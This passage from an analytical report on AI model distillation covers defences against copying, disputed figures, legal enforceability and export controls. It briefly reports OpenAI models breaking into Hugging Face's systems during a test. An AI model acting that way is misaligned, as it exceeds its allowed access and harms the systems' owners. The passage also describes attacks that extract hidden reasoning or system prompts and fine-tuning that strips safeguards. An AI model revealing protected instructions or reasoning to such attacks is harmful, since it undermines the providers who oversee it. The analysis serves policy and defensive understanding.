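OpenAI's comparison seems to contradict this, since its gap remained after reinforcement learning. This may be because OpenAI trained its weaker student directly on the summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues first expanded them into something closer to full traces. OpenAI also used only light reinforcement learning, and its tasks were longer and more varied than mathematics problems, which may explain some of the difference. If training directly on the summaries is the main reason, OpenAI's experiment overstates the value of hiding reasoning, because a copier could make better use of what the API returns.

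But rebuilding reasoning traces may work less well outside mathematics. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* cites work in which asking a model to justify a given answer produced worse training data. Javaheri and colleagues also lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on student models above 3 billion parameters, while competitors train models hundreds of times larger. Their study is good evidence that a defence can be judged effective too early, but weaker evidence that summaries fail to protect frontier models.

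### Defences that act on outputs

Providers can also change what the student learns from. The Trace Rewriting paper tested a method that rewrites the teacher's reasoning to make it poor training material. The Llama student's score on GSM8K fell from 57.7% to 8.6%. However, the paper measured this drop after ordinary training on the traces, the kind of evaluation that Javaheri and colleagues criticise.

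Another defence, antidistillation sampling, alters the teacher's choice of words so that students learn less from it. In a retest, it reduced the student's score after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, a student trained on lightly or moderately altered text had almost caught up with one trained on normal text. Even the light setting cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, which would probably be too much for paying customers. The only setting that did lasting damage to the student cut the teacher's performance by 86%.

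Copying is hard to prevent because customers and copiers often want the same information. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all the steps, and those steps are also good training data. Refusing a narrow category of requests can work better. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity requests frustrated a rival that wanted to copy its abilities in that field. They also block some legitimate security work, but Anthropic was already willing to accept that to prevent attacks.

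Since the July campaign, the main effort has gone into keeping full traces hidden. OpenAI said in its 30 September post that the people behind the campaign had got its models to reproduce protected reasoning where the requester could read it, without breaking its encryption or reaching stored conversations. Johnson reports that OpenAI had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July, was unsure whether all of it was related, and believed that other companies' models had the same weakness.

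The 16,000 requests at the July peak were attempts, and the post doesn't show how much reasoning the copiers obtained. For comparison, *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) trained student models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on public collections of about 17,000 and 114,000 examples. If every attempt had produced one usable trace, two days would have yielded roughly as many examples as the smaller collection.

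OpenAI then tested its new defences with six AI models acting as attackers. They could see only what an outside customer sees and could change their approach after each reply. Their average success rate at extracting the model's reasoning from earlier questions fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the current question, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Some of the improvement may come from the newer model rather than the new defences. Six automated attackers may also miss a method that a determined team would find in a few months.

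Protections against copying can also affect honest developers. GPT-6.2 now discards its later reasoning if a developer changes an earlier part of the conversation. An app that shortens old messages to save money may therefore pay for the model to repeat its reasoning, wait longer and get a worse answer. OpenAI offers a tool that shortens conversations while preserving the reasoning.

### What "90 to 99 percent" counts

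Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that the amount of data copiers harvest had fallen by "around 90 to 99 percent". The company also described this as a reduction of more than 90% in the rate of distillation.

The measurement is narrower than either description. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic as counting "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. The count leaves out ordinary answers, summaries and grades. If a copier gave up on hidden reasoning and collected twice as many answers instead, the count would still show an improvement for Anthropic. According to 日本時事新聞, the figure covers Anthropic's own platform, so it may also miss copying through cloud companies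 that host Claude.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose copiers took 100 million reasoning tokens a month and Anthropic recognised 80 million of them. If the recognised part fell by 95%, to 4 million, while the other 20 million stayed the same, the total would fall to 24 million. Anthropic would report a 95% reduction when the real reduction was 76%.

Reducing reasoning tokens also doesn't reduce copied ability by the same proportion. In Anthropic's own test, the student model trained on summaries still reached 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

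许 reports that Anthropic turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, gave up what it called meaningful revenue, and banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. This makes it hard to dismiss the effort as publicity, but it doesn't settle whether the motive was safety or competition, because a company might give up sales for either reason.

### Do copies lose their safeguards?

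Anthropic claimed in its February post that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but it presented no test of this. The Frontier Model Forum makes the more limited argument that copying abilities without the matching safety measures increases the risk of misuse.

A model copied through distillation could plausibly lack the original's safeguards. The student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if it is trained on such refusals or given other safety training. Someone who copies a model by sending it programming tasks will get few refusals and will probably filter those out. The provider's classifiers and account monitoring run outside the original model, so the student can't learn them from that model's answers.

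But the copier decides what to add afterwards. It may start from a model that already refuses some requests, or do its own safety training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for acceptable ways to answer politically sensitive questions, probably to train a model to avoid censored subjects, a restriction Claude itself doesn't have.

Additional training can also remove a model's safeguards without any copying. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that it could make models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google comply with harmful requests. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor such training when it runs on their own servers, but nobody can monitor it once a model's weights are public, whether the laboratory copied the model's abilities or developed them independently.

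A fair test of whether distillation removes safeguards would train two copies of the same model, one on a teacher's answers and the other on an equal amount of material from elsewhere, give both the same later training, and compare how often they refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's November experiment measured the students' cyber abilities, not their refusals. It supports the concern that copying spreads dangerous skills but doesn't show that copying removes safeguards. In October, Anthropic made the more careful claim that companies had in practice released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. Anthropic was criticizing those companies' choices, and its claim is better supported than a general claim that distillation removes safeguards.

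### How much of rivals' progress is copied?

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes a similar case and lists distillation among the methods that reliably let China's AI industry follow the US more quickly. The student experiments show that copying can improve a model. Laboratories would also hardly pay for millions of answers, or switch to a new Claude model within a day, if they thought the answers were useless.

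The size of the benefit is much harder to show. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to Anthropic's accusations, calls this the core question. DeepSeek's researchers reject the strongest claim, that the company built its R1 model with American companies' outputs. According to Javaheri and colleagues, this accusation first appeared in early 2025, was rebutted in *Nature* later that year, and resurfaced in 2026.

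The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues give sceptics some support. Reinforcement learning on a laboratory's own computers usually improved a student more than distillation did, so a copier that succeeds has probably done a lot of the work itself. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's abilities depend partly on the computing power available to train it, and Anthropic concedes that copying at scale requires advanced chips. But the best students in the experiments had both distillation and reinforcement learning, so copying could give a laboratory a useful head start even if most of its later progress came from its own work.

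The number of exchanges doesn't determine how much of a model was copied either, because a short grade and a complete solution to a programming task each count as one exchange. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. That is less than 1% of the total for the three laboratories, but more than the 114,000 examples in the larger public collection that researchers used to train models of up to 32 billion parameters. MiniMax's 13 million could matter much more, or could include a lot of repetition.

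The best evidence would come from training the same large model twice, once with the copied material and once without it. Only the accused laboratories have the data to do this, and they have good reason to report a small difference. Anthropic has reason to favour a high estimate. It supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it cites distillation to argue that Chinese progress doesn't prove those restrictions have failed.

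## Can the terms be enforced in law?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude. It cut off the access it knew about and asked the US government for tighter export controls. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company did not announce a lawsuit.

A provider can disable a key or close an account on its own in seconds, without proving anything to a judge. It needs a court to recover money, to stop a company from selling a model it has already trained, or to make a payment firm identify someone who used a false name. Only a government can prosecute those who copy a model or forbid other companies to supply them.

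*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley, examines whether US courts would enforce AI companies' terms. At the time, they knew of no model maker that had sought damages or a court order over a breach of its terms. Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139, filed in December 2024, was an easier case because the defendants were using stolen keys.

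### Who owes the provider anything

To win damages for breach of contract, a provider has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Agreement is rarely in doubt for an API, because a developer normally has to open an account and accept the terms to get a key. Agreement is harder to prove for websites. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram pages. Anyone could see those pages without logging in, and so without accepting Meta's terms.

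But a contract binds only the people who made it, and someone who wants to copy a model can often get its answers from someone other than the provider. Suppose the lease-advice firm publishes its chatbot's best answers as a free guide, and a laboratory trains a model on them. The firm's contract generally allows it to publish the answers, and the laboratory has no agreement with the provider. Henderson and Lemley point out that the competing-use clause does not bind third parties who obtain the text.

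Some sellers collect conversations on purpose. *License to Distill*, a guide by the investment firm Variant, describes routers that offer access to Anthropic's paid API and keep the conversations that pass through them, and a browser plug-in that would let users sell their own conversations. The seller may have broken a contract, but a student who sold a few hundred chats can't pay for the provider's losses. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers these purchases harder to stop than direct copying.

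The provider also has to prove its loss. The copier has usually paid for the answers, so the loss is the business that later went to the rival model. To measure it, the provider would have to show how much of that model's success came from the answers, which nobody has yet managed to do from outside. The limit on damages in OpenAI's agreement is less of an obstacle because it does not cover wilful misconduct, which would probably include deliberate copying.

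Under OpenAI's agreement, disputes go to arbitration, a private hearing with a binding result, if the parties can't settle them informally within 60 days. Arbitrators' decisions don't set precedents for the courts, so even if OpenAI won such a case, other developers might never learn whether the clause is valid.

A provider may never get an anonymous reseller into court, because it can't deliver legal papers to a false name. Even Microsoft could name only some of the Storm-2139 defendants. A Chinese laboratory is easy to name, but if it used a relay's accounts, the provider must first prove that the laboratory was using them. Arbitration could then help, since China has joined the New York Convention, a treaty that requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. However, a laboratory that never accepted the terms can argue that it never agreed to arbitrate.

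### Can a contract forbid what copyright allows?

Even a customer who clearly accepted a competing-use clause may have a defence. In the United States, state law governs most contracts, but the federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. This stops states from giving people control over the copying of material that Congress left free for everyone. A promise not to train on a model's answers may give the provider this kind of control and so be unenforceable.

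US appeals courts disagree about how far preemption reaches into contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. The appeals court in New York reached a different result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaking its terms by showing the transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected its contract claim because it amounted to a claim over copying. Henderson and Lemley consider Genius's position almost exactly that of an AI provider, which also claims no ownership of the text it wants to control.

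In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), X, formerly Twitter, sued a company that collected and sold public posts. Judge William Alsup, in California, found that X's claims conflicted with the purposes of copyright law. X did not own its users' posts, and its terms would have overridden fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission, and restricted material that nobody can own, such as user names. Alsup distinguished the standard terms that X imposed on hundreds of millions of people from contracts that two experienced companies negotiate. A ban on training rival models may therefore be easier to enforce in a negotiated order form than in terms the customer accepts with a click.

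On this analysis, courts are least likely to enforce the ban on building rival models, because it restricts both copying and competition. Competition law may also weigh against it, since courts are warier of conditions on dealing than of a simple refusal to deal. A ban on using the model to impersonate people is more likely to be enforced, because it protects them from harm. Rules on keys are probably even more enforceable, because a provider may generally refuse access to anyone, and a rule against lending a key governs who gets access rather than what people later do with the model's text.

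Two later essays take different sides. *Putting GenAI on Notice*, in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, argues that a company whose bot collects a website's pages, including terms that forbid this, has notice of those terms and is bound by them. This argument helps to show that a contract exists, but does not settle whether copyright law overrides it. It would also expose AI companies to contract claims if their own bots collected such pages. *Shadow Derivatives*, in the *Texas Law Review*, is closer to the "mirage" view. It accepts contracts in general but argues that courts should hesitate to enforce those that give one side exclusive control over learning that copyright law leaves free.

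Henderson and Lemley concede that a provider might win against a customer who really agreed to the terms, especially in the region covered by the federal appeals court in Chicago. They suggest that providers have been reluctant to sue because a ruling that enforced a provider's ban on copying would strengthen the case of every website whose text the provider had collected against that site's terms.

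### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright binds third parties who never agreed to a provider's terms, but providers usually assign any rights in a model's outputs to their customers, and there may be no rights to assign. The US Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance requires a human author. If someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words, so the poem has no copyright.

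Copyright may not protect a model's weights, since an automated process sets these billions of numbers and no person chooses them. It probably protects the code that runs the model, but someone who copies the model by training on its answers doesn't need that code. US law also forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office doesn't consider getting around a model's refusals to be a violation of this kind.

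Trade-secret law protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, whether or not the information has an author. According to *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, this protection is easy to get but fragile, because anyone may discover the secret independently or work it out by taking a product apart.

A provider that claimed its model's answers as trade secrets would face the objection that it had disclosed them to millions of customers. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) describes a similar problem in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, where a court dismissed a ChatGPT user's trade-secret claims because she had voluntarily disclosed her ideas to OpenAI while developing them with the chatbot. The provider would have a much better claim against someone who broke into its servers and took the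 model's weights.

Hidden reasoning lies between these cases, because the provider conceals it but a copier may get the model to reveal it. In a similar dispute, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI tool, accused its rival Pathway of tricking its model into revealing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The law firm Troutman (2025) expected OpenEvidence to point to its ban on such tricks, its monitoring and its quick response. Pathway could reply that the law permits reverse engineering, and that something the model freely reveals may not be a secret. The lease-advice firm would have the same difficulty protecting its own instructions.

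Reverse engineering an AI model seemed implausible until recently. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, recalls in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) that several members of a conference panel laughed in 2023 when she asked whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT. Lawyers now disagree about whether reverse engineering a model in breach of its terms of use counts as an "improper means" of getting a trade secret. In *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, Hrdy warns that courts have treated scraping as improper means in software cases, especially where the terms forbade it, and might do the same with distillation. People who never agreed to the terms could then be liable too.

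According to Rutgers, Hrdy argues that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act makes reverse engineering lawful and overrides state laws that would punish it. Courts could rule either way on prompts designed to extract secrets, according to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Even if the law favoured it, the provider would still have to link particular answers to the rival's abilities. The Chinese news site Huxiu also notes this difficulty in *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026).

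### When misuse counts as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Companies once used it against people who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that someone with lawful access does not break the Act just by using that access for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who uses its own key to train a rival model may therefore be in breach of contract but probably does not violate the Act, while someone who uses a stolen key probably does.

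The law is less clear on false accounts, because the provider did issue the key, but to an invented person. Banned users who return have a weaker defense. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. The decision came before *Van Buren*, but it suggests that a ban can help the provider in court even if the user returns within days, because the user can no longer argue that the provider had allowed the access.

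Providers have also considered the tort of trespass to property. In California the owner has to show harm to the computer itself (*Intel v. Hamidi*, 2003), which ordinary API requests don't cause. The rule elsewhere is less certain.

### A copied interface

Trademark law suits a copied interface better because it protects names and logos. A website that falsely calls itself Claude can infringe Anthropic's rights even if its owner has never had an API key.

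Trade dress extends this protection to a product's overall appearance, but a chat window often won't qualify. The Supreme Court held in *Wal-Mart v. Samara* (2000) that a product's design is protected only if buyers have come to associate it with one source. It refused protection to a functional feature in *TrafFix v. Marketing Displays* (2001). The usual chat layout, with a text box below the conversation, is useful and appears in nearly every chatbot. A provider would have to identify a distinctive combination of colours, lettering and icons and show that users were likely to confuse the two products. Its case would be good against a fraudulent imitation but poor against an honest rival that displayed its own name.

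### The fairness objection

Anthropic's accusation in February met with little sympathy. Five months earlier, the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle claims that it had downloaded the books from pirate libraries. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) compared Anthropic to a cat that reports another cat for fishing from the same pier.

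Henderson and Lemley make the objection in legal terms, arguing that AI companies defend training on other people's work as fair use, then write contracts that deny the same defence to anyone who wants to learn from their models. The comparison is also awkward for the providers because they claim no copyright in their models' answers, whereas authors owned the copyright in the books used for training.

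The providers answer that learning from published work creates something new. Anthropic also accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate method, but it objects to laboratories that used false accounts to copy a competitor's product and get round its regional ban.

The ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which preceded the authors' settlement, gives this answer some support. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the district court found training a model "exceedingly" transformative, which favours fair use, but found that Anthropic could still be liable for how it got the books. A company can therefore break the law in how it obtains material even when learning from that material is lawful. That distinction helps Anthropic against copiers who use false accounts, but it does not help justify the competing-use clause, which also applies to a customer who pays for every answer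 under its own name.

### Bills, blacklists and export rules

Because a lawsuit offers so little against a foreign laboratory, supporters of stronger protection have turned to Washington.

| US measure | What it does or would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Would use export controls and sanctions against foreign copiers | House reportedly passed it by July; not law by mid-November |
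| Bipartisan bill on distillation guidance | Would have the federal standards institute, NIST, develop guidance on distillation attacks | Proposed in October |
| White House memorandum | Defines foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat | Issued by July |
| Entity List | Would restrict what companies may supply to Chinese laboratories | No listing over distillation by mid-October |
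| Rule on remote computing | Requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November; open to comment until 19 January 2027 |

The report of the House vote comes from Huxiu. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government on 15 November to pass the bill. The guidance bill, which Johnson (2026) describes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, would also bring companies together on cyber defence. Guidance could help providers recognise copying, but would not by itself give them a better claim in court.

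Companies need a licence to supply US goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not added Chinese laboratories to the list over distillation, and Hansen was still calling for it to do so a month later. China has threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain its AI models. Feldman argued on 23 November that Washington already has the tools to act against resellers, which suggests that it had made little use of those tools.

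Lists of restricted firms also go out of date. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, compares the problem to the spyware trade, where corporate structures change faster than restrictions on named firms. It wants rules that also cover subsidiaries and resellers. In July, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two providers had confirmed supplying Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Two months later, US agencies accused Alibaba of copying American models.

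The November rule is the most concrete of these measures, but it deals with chips rather than model answers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A laboratory could still buy answers from a relay but might find it harder to rent the computers to train a model on those answers. The rule also formally removed an export category for model weights that the government had created in January 2025 and soon decided not to enforce.

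### The June 2026 withdrawal

Governments can also override a provider's control of its own models. A letter of 12 June 2026, issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models in response. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) explains that Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) describes the controls as "unprecedented".

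Access through an API makes such an order hard to follow precisely, since not even the lease-advice firm knows the citizenship of the tenants who use its website.

The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and access returned on 1 July. Cody argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere.

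Members of the House later proposed a broader power of this kind. Their bill, introduced after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

Developers who had built on Fable 5 lost access to it for 19 days. Appealing to Anthropic would have achieved nothing because Anthropic had not made the decision. The developers were also unlikely to receive compensation, since Anthropic's terms let it suspend a service that the law forbids. OpenAI's customers would be in a similar position. OpenAI's agreement lets them leave on 30 days' notice if an update materially reduces what the service does, but an interruption like the one in June would be over by then.

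The order named only two models, so developers could presumably switch to an older Claude model or to another provider. Those who had already tested their product on a second model could switch quickly. The others had to adapt their product while their customers waited, without knowing whether Fable 5 would be back before they finished.
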